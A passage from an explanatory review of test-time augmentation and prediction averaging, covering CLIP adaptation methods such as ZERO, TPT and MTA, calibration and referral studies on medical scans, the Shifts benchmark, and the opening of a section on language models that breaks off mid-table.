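The proposed remedy, ZERO, makes the views, keeps the most confident ones, and sets the softmax temperature to zero before averaging. At zero temperature, each view gives its top class a probability of 1, so averaging amounts to counting votes. A wrong prediction made with high confidence then has no more influence than a correct one made with low confidence. ZERO normally keeps 30 percent of the views, or about 19, and breaks ties using the next most confident views.

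The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the mean over ten datasets with more specialized classes, such as flowers, aircraft and textures.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Ten specialized datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original image | 66.7 | 60.9 | 46.1 | 74.0 | 47.9 | 63.6 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 77.1 | 54.8 | 64.8 |
| ZERO | 69.3 | 64.2 | 48.4 | 77.2 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
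| ZERO with seven prompts | 71.2 | 65.2 | 50.6 | 80.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 |

ZERO beat TPT on ImageNet and all four shifted versions, by the widest margin on ImageNet-A, but was slightly behind on the specialized datasets. It took 0.06 seconds per image and 1.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.57 seconds and 17.7 gigabytes for TPT. The last row also combines seven wordings of the prompt, such as variations on "a photo of a dog". This helped about as much as, or more than, replacing TPT with ZERO. TPT can't easily combine wordings because it tunes a single prompt.

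### What happens to the confidence

ZERO is designed for accuracy and discards the confidence values. This avoids the overconfidence of the views but gives the user no measure of how much to trust the answer. A user who needs a probability could take the share of votes, but the votes come from overlapping crops of one image and can all agree on a wrong answer.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a way to correct the confidence of adapted vision-language models. It compares the entropy of the adapted prediction with that of CLIP's ordinary prediction for the same image. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, the method divides the adapted logits by the smallest temperature that restores the original value. This preserves the ranking of the classes and requires no labels. One could apply the same correction to averaged logits, but not to ZERO's votes.

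The correction relies on CLIP's original uncertainty being about right. That seems reasonable for the five ImageNet datasets, where Farina and colleagues measured an ECE below 0.1 on the original images. But if averaging makes more answers correct, restoring the original entropy could leave the model underconfident.

### Crops that mislead CLIP

ZERO lowered CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images labeled by land type, from 42.0 percent with the original image to 34.3 percent, or to 39.6 percent when ZERO kept only a tenth of the views. Farina and colleagues show a forest image for which CLIP's three most confident predictions on crops are all "highway or road", with probabilities between 0.73 and 0.76. The crops of such an image look much alike, so a vote among them corrects few errors.

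CLIP was right on only 35.2 percent of the retained EuroSAT views, about 7 percentage points less than on the originals. The same connection holds across the other nine specialized datasets, where the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy on crops and the gain from ZERO was −0.95. On pictures of pets, CLIP was 2.1 points less accurate on the retained crops than on the originals, and ZERO lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On pictures of human actions, CLIP was 0.5 points more accurate on the crops, and ZERO raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

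Farina and colleagues suggest that a crop can enlarge a car's logo or the name of an airline, which CLIP can read, but can also cut off the stem that helps identify a flower. A user with a few labelled images could therefore check whether CLIP does as well on crops as on whole images before using ZERO.

### MTA weights views by density

A confidence filter either keeps or drops each view, based only on CLIP's confidence in its prediction. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, instead weight the views by how close their embeddings are to one another. They reason that crops showing the object should have embeddings close to one another and to that of the original image, while crops that miss it should have embeddings farther away.

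Their method, MTA, looks for a point m in a dense region of embeddings. It gives each view p a weight y_p and repeats two updates until the values settle:

y_p ∝ exp( [ K(f_p − m) + λ Σ_q w_pq y_q ] / λ_y )

m ← Σ_p y_p K(f_p − m) f_p / Σ_p y_p K(f_p − m)

Here f_p is the embedding of view p, and K is a bell-shaped curve that is high when f_p is near m. The affinity w_pq is the sum over all classes of the product of the two views' probabilities, so it is high when both views favour the same class. A view therefore gets a large weight if it lies near m or if its prediction agrees with those of other heavily weighted views. The second update moves m to the weighted mean of the nearby embeddings.

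MTA starts its search for m from the embedding of the original image. Zanella and Ben Ayed set λ to 4 and λ_y to 0.2 for every dataset. Once m converges, MTA picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to m. MTA averages embeddings, whereas TPT averages probabilities and ZERO averages votes.

MTA reached 57.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet-A, between TPT and ZERO, and 64.6 percent on the ten specialized datasets. On EuroSAT it reached 38.7 percent, which was also worse than using the original image alone. It ran nearly three times as fast as TPT. More views helped up to about 128, but 16 gave roughly half of the possible gain on ImageNet and its variants.

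Zanella and Ben Ayed tested the view weights by removing them. These are average accuracies over all 15 datasets:

| Use of the views | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image only | 62.1% |
| Search for a dense region, without view weights | 59.9% |
| The 10 percent most confident views | 63.3% |
| MTA's weights | 64.1% |
| MTA's weights, with affinities from image embeddings | 63.2% |

Without the view weights, using 64 views was worse than using the original image alone. MTA's lead over the confidence filter disappeared when the affinities came from image embeddings, so MTA also depends on CLIP's prediction for each view. Much of the confidence filter's average came from ImageNet-A, and the filter was less consistent on the other datasets.

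### What each step contributes

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured each step of the recipe by varying it while keeping the others fixed. They stored the embeddings of the 64 views so that every variant used the same crops. On ImageNet-A, selecting the views contributed 18.94 percentage points, aggregating them contributed 2.13, and the gradient step contributed −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

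The 18.94 points are more than ZERO's whole 11.7-point advantage over the original image in Farina and colleagues' tests. Much of selection's benefit therefore probably comes from undoing the harm done by crops that miss the object. This fits Zanella and Ben Ayed's finding that using unweighted views does worse than using none.

Other ways of aggregating the selected views added at most 0.20 points of accuracy. Once the views are selected, the choice between averaging probabilities and counting votes therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy, although it does affect the confidence values.

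Part of the reason why the gradient step adds so little is visible in the gradient itself. If H is the entropy of the averaged prediction and z_jc is the logit that view j gives to class c,

∂H/∂z_jc = −(1/N) Σ_c′ p_jc p_jc′ ln( p̄_c / p̄_c′ )

The product p_jc p_jc′ is large only if view j gives substantial probability to both classes c and c′. With two classes, it is 0.25 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.0099 for a 99/1 prediction, about 25 times smaller. The filter keeps the most confident views, which influence the gradient least. The logarithm is positive if the average probability of c is higher than that of c′, so each pair of classes moves the view's prediction towards the class with the higher average probability.

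Lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction does not necessarily make the views agree, either. That entropy equals the mean entropy of the individual views plus their disagreement, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam give an example of a step that lowers the total while increasing the disagreement.

They don't claim to have proved that the step has no effect. The optimizer's first step uses only the sign of each gradient component, and the logits moved in the direction given by the formula only 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The evidence is the measured difference of −0.03 points and a test of MEMO, an older method that updates a network's weights and does not select views. MEMO's step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of the 54 settings they tried.

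### Errors that better selection could fix

Selection matters most, so Sukumar and Thayasiyam examined how well entropy selects views. They call an error reducible if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the correct class. Between 49 and 73 percent of errors were reducible. Choosing better among the existing views could correct these errors without a better model.

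The AUC here is the chance that a random correct view of an image has lower entropy than a random incorrect one, so it measures how well entropy ranks the views. Over all images, the AUC was 0.788 for the ViT-B/16 encoder and 0.738 for a 50-layer ResNet, an older type of encoder. On reducible errors, it was 0.503 and 0.501, practically the 0.5 expected by chance.

Confident views dominate the average, so selecting images on which the average is wrong could by itself favour images with confident, wrong views. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore split each image's views into two random halves. They used one half to decide whether the image counted as a reducible error and the other to compute the AUC. The AUC was nearly the same as without the split.

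The split removes the effect of chance in drawing the crops, but both halves still come from the same image. If a photograph's background reliably makes CLIP confident in the wrong class, confident views will be wrong in both halves. The AUC near 0.5 therefore describes the images left over after selection by entropy has fixed the easier ones, and doesn't mean that entropy was a poor choice.

In terms of accuracy on the reducible errors, the difference between entropy and an ideal selection is very large:

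| Selection rule | Accuracy on reducible errors |
|---|---|
| Random views | 17.17% |
| Lowest entropy | 20.15% |
| Oracle, which uses the correct labels | 84.03% |

Selection by entropy beat random selection by 2.98 points (95 percent interval 1.28 to 4.72), but this is only about 4.5 percent of the gap between random selection and the oracle. The oracle's figure is a generous upper limit because one of the 64 crops can produce the correct class by luck, and no rule without labels could identify that crop.

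Entropy contains no information about which class a view favours. A view that gives "dog" 90 percent and one that gives "grass" 90 percent can have the same entropy. To measure the effect of this missing information, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two versions of a model to predict how much probability a view gives to the correct class. One version received the view's probabilities sorted by size, and the other received them in class order. Keeping the class order raised accuracy by 8.60 points on average, and it helped in all 40 combinations of eight datasets and five encoders. Both versions needed labels for training, so the experiment measures the available information and isn't a method for unlabelled images.

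Scoring views by how central their embeddings are, or by how similar they are to the original image's embedding, did slightly worse than chance on reducible errors, with an AUC of 0.454 for the ViT-B/16 encoder. MTA uses related information, but its weights also depend on the predictions, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam didn't run it. MTA's results over whole datasets don't show how well it does on these images.

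### Ranking views by crop area

The program that makes the crops knows how much of the image each one covers. Sukumar and Thayasiyam used this number, which does not depend on CLIP's response at all. They rank the views of each image once by entropy and once by area, and keep the m views with the best combined rank:

(1 − ω) · rank by confidence + ω · rank by area

With ω = 0, this is the usual entropy rule. Adding crop area raised the average accuracy over 15 datasets by 0.98 points, from 63.2 to 64.2 percent. Accuracy rose on 14 datasets, with statistically significant gains on seven, and fell by 0.8 points on a dataset of textures. The gain was 3.1 points on EuroSAT and 2.8 on pets, two datasets where ZERO had lowered accuracy, but only 0.3 on ImageNet-A.

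Tsallis entropy, a different formula for entropy, recovered part of the same improvement, reaching 63.6 percent without using crop area. Combining it with crop area added little. Sukumar and Thayasiyam had predicted a combined gain of 1.81 points and measured 1.11. In eight tests under a stricter procedure, the combination never beat the better of the two single rules.

The comparisons used stored samples of 2,000 images per dataset, which is two per class on ImageNet, so differences smaller than about half a point on a single dataset are unreliable. The new rule had two tuned parameters, ω and m, while the entropy rule kept its published setting. Sukumar and Thayasiyam chose the parameters for each fifth of the images using the other four fifths, so an image's own result could not influence its parameters. Some of the gain could still come from choosing a better number of views rather than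 from crop area.

Nobody knows why crop area helps. Sukumar and Thayasiyam wrote down two explanations before testing them, and both failed. They can forecast which datasets will benefit, because the AUC of crop area on reducible errors had a rank correlation of 0.949 with the gain. The forecast requires correct labels to determine which views are right, although they describe it as label-free. A user with only unlabelled images could record the crop areas but couldn't make the forecast or tune ω and m in this way.

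### The case for gradient steps

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, reached a similar view of TPT through different experiments. They compared more than 20 methods in one code base and varied TPT's settings. Using more views raised its accuracy by 3.8 points, and the confidence filter added about 3.0 points. Taking 20 gradient steps instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0 to 56.1 percent but took 15 times as long.

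The 4-point gain from extra steps is compatible with Sukumar and Thayasiyam's −0.03 because the two experiments measure different things. TPT answers from the original image, so information from the other views can reach the answer only through gradient steps, and more steps can transfer more of it. The averaged prediction that Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested already contains this information. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, ZERO reached 56.1 percent on ImageNet-A without any gradient step, compared with 52.1 percent for TPT.

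Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across batches of images. Entropy can thus be a good guide to CLIP's accuracy on a batch without identifying the right view of an image that CLIP gets wrong.

They think what matters is which part of the model changes and whether that change suits the shift, so they don't conclude that gradient steps are useless. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their methods. The corrupted images have noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at the highest of five severity levels.

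| Method | What changes at test time | Four natural shifts | Ten specialized datasets | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| ZERO | nothing | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| MTA | nothing | 60.8 | 64.9 | 25.4 |
| TPT | the prompt | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | the class embeddings | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| Tent | normalization layers | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| DeYO | normalization layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

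TPS, which uses a gradient to shift the text embedding of each class, did best on the natural shifts. Huang and colleagues see such small updates as a compromise that keeps the flexibility of gradient-based adaptation with less computation. TPS's 2.1-point lead over ZERO supports this view, but in Farina and colleagues' tests, ZERO gained about 2.5 points on the same four datasets just by using seven prompts. A comparison with identical prompts would show how much of the lead comes from the gradient.

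*Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) also argues for gradient updates. Its method, TTL, did better than plain CLIP and TPT, and still did with a second image encoder without any new tuning. However, beating TPT doesn't show that a gradient is necessary, because ZERO and MTA also beat TPT on natural shifts without one.

The argument for gradient updates is strongest for corrupted images. On these, ZERO was 2.6 points less accurate than plain CLIP and MTA was no better than CLIP, while DeYO gained 9.5 points. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur change the statistics of the features inside the image encoder. Adapting the normalization layers can correct this directly, whereas every crop of a noisy photograph is still noisy. TPT lowered accuracy on all three types of noise, for example from 13.3 to 8.9 percent on Gaussian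 noise, but small gains on most other corruptions offset these losses.

The design of the update matters too, since Tent adapts the same kind of layers as DeYO but gained only 1.4 points. Unlike averaging with a fixed model, gradient updates also risk collapse. *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) warns that a model can minimize entropy by assigning every image to one arbitrary class. When Huang and colleagues ran TPT without resetting its prompt between images, accuracy fell below 10 percent within about 2,000 images and eventually to around 3 percent.

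## Studies on medical scans and other data from practice

Most of the benchmarks so far use everyday photographs, often with artificial corruptions. Medical scans, weather records and driving logs add shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital or climate, and decisions that depend on uncertainty, such as whether a doctor should check a result. In all the studies below, however, researchers ran models on stored data with known answers and did not observe a clinic or vehicle that relied on the averages. Several studies also took their training and test cases from the same source, so they test averaging on realistic data but not under distribution shift.

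### Fetal brains and brain tumours

Researchers had already used test-time augmentation to make predictions on medical images more accurate. Wang and colleagues also asked whether variation in predictions across augmented views shows where a segmentation is wrong. They trained networks to outline the brain in MRI slices of 60 fetuses and tumours in 285 sets of brain scans. At test time they combined the predictions from 20 runs per fetal slice and 40 per tumour scan, with random flips, rotations, changes of scale and noise applied to the images.

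The table gives Dice scores for one type of network, the U-Net. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined size, so 100 percent is perfect. "Augmented" means the network also trained on altered images.

| Method at test time | Fetal brain, plain training | Fetal brain, augmented | Tumour, plain training | Tumour, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
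| Single run | 90.3% | 91.9% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.4% | 92.0% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Test-time augmentation | 91.6% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| Both | 91.9% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

Test-time augmentation added 0.8 to 1.4 points across the networks tested, while dropout added at most 0.3. Networks never trained on altered images gained slightly more than the others, so a lack of such training can't by itself explain the losses in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*.

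Dropout mostly marked the edge of the predicted region as uncertain, even when the network had missed part of a tumour or outlined too large an area. Variation across views marked more of these larger mistakes as uncertain, so fewer wrong pixels appeared certain.

Wang and colleagues also computed one uncertainty value for a whole structure by dividing the standard deviation of its volume across runs by the mean volume. For example, a tumour with a mean volume of 30 millilitres and a standard deviation of 3 millilitres has a value of 0.1. Higher values tended to go with worse Dice scores, so a clinic could in principle use them to choose which scans to check. But the test patients came from the same collections as the training patients, so the study doesn't show whether this would work with a new scanner.

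Averaging over weights was less successful in another segmentation study. *Multimodal Posterior Sampling-based Uncertainty in PD-L1 Segmentation from H&E Images* (Kinakh, Rios-Muñoz and Muñoz-Barrutia, 2025) averages the predictions of copies of a network saved at different points of one training run to outline lung tumour regions that carry a protein relevant to immunotherapy. This approach had a Dice score of 0.805, compared with 0.816 for the standard method, which averages networks trained on different parts of the data. The saved copies also provided an uncertainty map, but it overstated the error rate where uncertainty was medium or high.

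### Skin cancer images from other hospitals

Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, tested their method on images from new hospitals. They trained networks on images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The shifted test sets contained 830 images from New York and 295 from Sydney, taken with different equipment.

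The method first fits an ordinary calibration correction, such as temperature scaling, to unaltered validation images. At test time, it averages the logits for the original image and four copies with small random changes in angle, zoom, shape and brightness, then applies the correction. Rahaman and Thiery recommend fitting the temperature to the averaged predictions instead, which would also correct for any confidence lost in averaging.

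On familiar skin images, averaging predictions over the views in addition to temperature scaling raised the mean accuracy of nine networks from 85.1 to 86.9 percent and lowered their Brier score from 0.212 to 0.193. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.027 to 0.033, possibly because nothing corrected for the confidence lost through averaging. ECE also rose with the other three calibration methods, but the increase was always smaller than the spread between networks.

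On the New York and Sydney images, the views improved the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. Hekler and colleagues do not report ECE for these images, and both scores also depend on accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better calibration. They did measure ECE on CIFAR-100 images with 19 types of artificial corruption, and the views lowered it for every type.

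Half the images in the two training collections showed melanoma, compared with 26 percent of the New York images, so the shift is not purely a covariate shift.

Hekler and colleagues also simulated referral. The system keeps a prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise sends the image to a dermatologist. These are the results for one network on the New York images:

| Confidence threshold | No correction | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling and views |
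|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 806 kept, 71.3% correct | 760 kept, 72.6% correct | 743 kept, 75.0% correct |
| 0.80 | 760 kept, 72.6% correct | 540 kept, 75.2% correct | 540 kept, 78.7% correct |
| 0.90 | 711 kept, 73.3% correct | 330 kept, 80.6% correct | 310 kept, 83.2% correct |
| 0.95 | 666 kept, 74.3% correct | 130 kept, 83.8% correct | 119 kept, 85.7% correct |

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of images by confidence, only how many images pass a given threshold. In the table, the uncorrected network at a threshold of 0.80 and the temperature-scaled one at 0.60 both kept 760 images, with the same accuracy. A hospital that always refers the same number of images would gain nothing from temperature scaling.

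Averaging over views can change both the ranking and the answers. At a threshold of 0.80, both corrected systems kept 540 images, and the one that averaged over views got about 19 more of them right.

The remaining errors are serious. At the highest threshold, the system with views referred 711 of the 830 images to a dermatologist and got 17 of the other 119 wrong, although its confidence in each was above 95 percent. Answering "harmless" for every New York image would be right 74 percent of the time. Accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, although a clinic would not consider them equally bad.

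### Calibrating a CT model from outside

Commercial radiology software often returns only a probability, so a hospital can't retrain the model or switch on dropout. Le and colleagues tested whether a hospital could improve the calibration of such a black-box model by feeding it altered scans.

The researchers simulated the commercial software with MERLIN, a large network for CT scans. They adapted it to detect pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), and used only the output probabilities. They trained three models with different random seeds for each task. The embolism test set contained 3,676 scans, and 24 percent of the patients had the condition. The haemorrhage test set contained 4,354 scans, and 41 percent of the patients had the condition.

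The 18 altered copies of each scan came from six kinds of change at three strengths. Three kinds were geometric (scaling, rotation and shearing), and three imitated scanning problems (motion blur, noise and undersampling). A radiologist checked that the changes were clinically plausible. For example, a scan with medium undersampling resembles one taken with half the radiation dose.

Le and colleagues' own method, DualTTA, learns a weight for each altered copy of a scan. Like V-ATTA, it then blends the weighted mean of the copies' predictions, p̂, with the prediction for the original scan, p₀, giving p̂ a learned share ω. V-ATTA reduces ω whenever the blend would change the predicted class. DualTTA does the same unless p̂ is more confident than p₀ by more than 0.10, in which case it uses the full learned ω even if the predicted class changes.

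Suppose the original scan gives "embolism" a probability of 0.45, the weighted copies give it 0.69, and ω is 0.6. The original prediction is then "no embolism" with confidence 0.55, while the copies predict "embolism" with confidence 0.69. Because these confidences differ by 0.14, DualTTA uses the full ω and returns 0.594, which changes the answer to "embolism". If the copies had given 0.62, the difference would be only 0.07, and DualTTA would reduce ω to keep the result just below 0.5.

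Le and colleagues say this rule corrects overconfident errors, but it can't correct the most confident ones. If the original confidence is 0.90 or higher, p̂ can't exceed it by more than 0.10, so DualTTA can lower the confidence but never change the answer.

The table gives means over the three seeds. Temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble do not use altered scans. Dropout averaged 100 runs, and the ensemble averaged the three models.

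| Method | Embolism: ECE | Brier score | Haemorrhage: ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Plain mean of views | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Maximum per class | 0.336 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
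| GPS, up to three views | 0.206 | 0.215 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| AugTTA | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

DualTTA had the lowest ECE on both tasks, and taking the maximum was the worst choice. The plain mean improved the ECE for embolism but slightly worsened it for haemorrhage, where the model was already fairly well calibrated.

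DualTTA's lead over V-ATTA is uncertain. On embolism, their ECEs differed by 0.020, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.041 and 0.030. On haemorrhage, DualTTA, V-ATTA, the deep ensemble and temperature scaling all had ECEs between 0.029 and 0.032, and the ensemble had the best Brier score.

Le and colleagues class temperature scaling as a method that needs access to the model's internals. With only two classes, though, a hospital can calculate the difference between the logits from the output probability p, as ln(p / (1 − p)), and divide it by a temperature. For haemorrhage, this could give nearly the same ECE as DualTTA with one run per scan instead of 19.

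Temperature scaling didn't help with embolism detection. It moves two-class probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, so it can't lower them all. If the model typically gave probabilities around 0.5, although only 24 percent of patients had an embolism, no single temperature would fix the problem. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, could lower every probability. Le and colleagues did not test it, so it is unclear whether better calibration for embolism detection requires altered scans or just a different correction.

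The embolism model was also weak. Predicting a 24 percent chance of embolism for every patient would give an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, slightly better than DualTTA's 0.185. (These Brier scores appear to count only the error in the probability of disease, which is half the two-class sum used earlier.) For haemorrhage, the same kind of constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.242, far worse than any method in the table.

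Averaging did not consistently improve the models' ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. For embolism, the AUC was 0.651 with the original scan and 0.635 with AugTTA. For haemorrhage, it was about 0.94 to 0.96 with every method.

Combining all 18 changes gave a lower ECE for embolism than using one kind of change or one strength, but the choice made little difference for haemorrhage. Le and colleagues fitted the weights to labelled scans from the same source as the test scans and had no separate shifted test set. Their results therefore show that a hospital might calibrate a closed model on its own patients, but they don't show that the calibration would hold after a change of scanner.

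### Which pixels should a person check?

A person can also check only part of an image. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested whether uncertainty values show which pixels need checking. The task was to outline blood vessels in photographs of the retina, with 20 test images from the DRIVE dataset.

Maganti ran the network on six orientations of each image and used the variance of the predictions at each pixel as its uncertainty. The error rate was 6.4 percent across all pixels and 1.3 percent across those that remained after the most uncertain quarter of each image was referred, so the referred pixels contained about 85 percent of the errors.

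A second rule also considers how close the average probability p is to 0.5. It multiplies the uncertainty u by a factor that is largest at 0.5:

s = u · (1 − 2|p − 0.5|)

If two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, the one with a p of 0.52 gets a score of 0.048 and the one with a p of 0.92 gets 0.008, so the system refers the borderline pixel first. With test-time augmentation, this rule did little better than a simple threshold on u. Both lowered the error rate by 55.1 percent, with the rule referring 12.1 percent of pixels and the threshold 13.2 percent. The rule helped much more with dropout, where it lowered the error rate by 48.8 percent while referring 10.9 percent of pixels. The threshold lowered it by 26.5 percent while referring 33.4 percent.

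Maganti's results give mixed support for the paper's claim that uncertainty remains reliable on unfamiliar data. When the network was applied to two other retinal datasets without retraining, its Dice score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The AUC of the uncertainty values fell only from 0.85 to 0.846 and 0.835. This AUC is the chance that a random wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a random correct one. Mild noise and blur had a much larger effect, lowering the Dice score from 0.76 to 0.52 and the AUC from 0.77 to 0.65. On these degraded images, referral reduced the error rate by only 7.9 percent, compared with 45.6 percent on clean images.

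The network was also confident in some of its errors, such as mistaking bright reflections for vessels. A reviewer who checks only the referred pixels would miss them.

The numbers warrant some caution because the AUC for dropout with 30 runs is 0.722 in one table and 0.838 in another. Maganti also assigned a single run an AUC of 0.5, as if it gave no uncertainty estimate, although the run's probabilities already show which pixels are borderline.

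Maganti and Gowda (2026) addressed some of these problems in an October 2026 follow-up, *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*. They used four datasets, two of retinal images, one of skin lesions and one of bowel polyps. They found that the earlier study had understated how well dropout can perform by applying it only near the network's output. With dropout in several layers and the same number of runs for both methods, test-time augmentation still identified wrong pixels better in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 0.035 in AUC.

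The next table compares the methods by the AUC of the disagreement part of their entropy.

| Dataset | Dropout, 6 runs | Dropout, 50 runs | Test-time augmentation, 6 views | Deep ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, retina | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.799 |
| FIVES, retina | 0.859 | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| ISIC, skin | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| Kvasir, polyps | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.907 |

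Deep ensembles were significantly better than test-time augmentation on FIVES and ISIC, significantly worse on DRIVE, and about equal on Kvasir. With 50 runs, dropout matched test-time augmentation on DRIVE and performed better than it on FIVES. The choice of method therefore depends on the dataset and the available computation.

Ranking pixels by how close their probability is to 0.5 did nearly as well as ranking them by variation across views. It takes much less computation and needs no measure of disagreement. Variation across views did better in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, but only by a small margin on average, and it did worse in the other two.

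In practice, a doctor would check regions or whole images, not scattered pixels, and the unit of review can change which method looks best. On DRIVE, changing the unit reversed the ranking of methods in 63 percent of the settings that Maganti and Gowda tried. For polyps, dropout found 46 percent of the errors when the system referred fixed blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, but 80 percent when it referred the most uncertain patches.

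Maganti and Gowda also trained small models to predict errors from uncertainty, confidence and local image features. In one polyp test where the system referred a fifth of the pixels, this raised the share of errors caught from 58 to 87 percent with dropout, but only from 93 to 94 percent with test-time augmentation. The error predictors did not transfer reliably to other datasets or networks, where they beat plain uncertainty in eight of 18 cases and lost in seven.

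Some apparent errors may not be errors. Two people who marked the vessels in DRIVE disagreed on 5.3 percent of the pixels, nearly always within two pixels of a vessel's edge. Uncertainty estimates could locate these ambiguous areas, but within them the estimates were close to chance at predicting where the network differed from the reference.

Both studies assume that a reviewer would correct every referred mistake. Neither tested this with doctors or measured how long the review would take.

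### Weather, translation and driving

Referral is also part of the Shifts benchmark, which covers three tasks outside medicine. Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, took most of its data from services run by the technology company Yandex and compared single models with ensembles on three kinds of shift:

- **Weather:** The models trained on tropical, dry and mild climates and then predicted temperature and precipitation in snowy and polar ones, at a later time of year.
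- **Translation:** The models learned to translate from English to Russian mainly from news and parliamentary text, and the shifted test set consisted of Reddit posts with slang and spelling mistakes.
- **Driving:** The models predicted the paths of nearby vehicles. They trained on dry weather in Moscow, and the shifted test set came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain and snow.

The weather ensembles had ten models, the translation ensemble three and the driving ensemble five. The driving results are for behavioural cloning, a model that learns to imitate recorded driving.

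| Task and score | Familiar data: single model → ensemble | Shifted data: single model → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, typical error (°C) | 1.60 → 1.52 | 2.60 → 2.37 |
| Precipitation, accuracy | 66.7% → 68.2% | 44.5% → 46.7% |
| Translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 29.5 → 30.1 | 21.0 → 21.5 |
| Driving, average distance from the true path | 1.10 → 1.03 | 1.41 → 1.30 |

Ensembles improved every score but recovered little of the performance lost to the shift. Malinin and colleagues argue that ensembles are robust because each member learns different misleading cues, whose effects partly cancel out. In translation, however, the ensemble gained about half a BLEU point on both kinds of text, so the gap of more than eight points between them stayed the same. Most of the difficulty with Reddit posts was therefore common to all three models.

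To simulate referring uncertain cases to an expert, Malinin and colleagues replace the model's predictions with correct answers, starting with the most uncertain. They plot the remaining error against the share of predictions kept and measure the area under the curve. This area is small if the model makes few errors or if its worst errors are among its most uncertain predictions.

For temperature, the ensemble reduced this area by 42 percent, from 2.32 to 1.34. Its mean squared error was only about 14 percent lower, so most of the benefit came from ranking the errors better. The area fell by about 9 percent for precipitation and by less than 1 percent for translation. For driving, it fell from 12.9 to 10.6 with behavioural cloning but rose from 14.3 to 15.2 with the deep imitative model. Averaging can thus make referral more useful on real shifted data, but not for every model.

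In the weather tasks, the ensemble's disagreement was better than its total uncertainty at separating familiar from shifted cases, with an AUC of 0.80 versus 0.66 for temperature. Total uncertainty was better at identifying poor predictions. This is plausible because a familiar case can be hard to predict and an unfamiliar one can be easy.

For driving, uncertainty hardly detected the shift, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53. Malinin and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's future path is very uncertain even in familiar places. A car approaching a junction in Moscow may turn either way, so high uncertainty doesn't imply an unfamiliar city.

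Later work on the driving data aims to improve uncertainty estimates without averaging more models. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (2021) uses a separate network to estimate the uncertainty of a whole traffic scene, so the prediction model needs only one forward pass. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) trains the benchmark's two types of driving model with an extra loss term meant to make uncertainty rise and fall with the size of the error.

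## Experiments with language models

The translation ensemble in the Shifts benchmark consisted of three separately trained models. Training a large language model even once costs too much for most users, and many companies sell access only through an interface that returns text. Most experiments on averaging in language models therefore use a single fixed model and average its predictions over different versions of the question.

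The views of a question can be paraphrases, copies with small changes such as extra punctuation, or versions with a clarification added. If the model gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, the user can average them across views, as with images. Otherwise, the user collects written answers and treats the share that agree as the confidence. A second model usually has to group these answers by meaning first, because different wordings, such as "the United States" and "USA", can be the same answer.

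### When a paraphrase asks a different question

Flipping a photograph of a dog never turns it into a cat, but a paraphrase can easily change the correct answer. In this invented example, a model answers five versions of a question:

| Version | Probability of "yes" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does an adult with a cold need antibiotics? | 0.05 | no |
| Should adults take antibiotics for a cold? | 0.05 | no |
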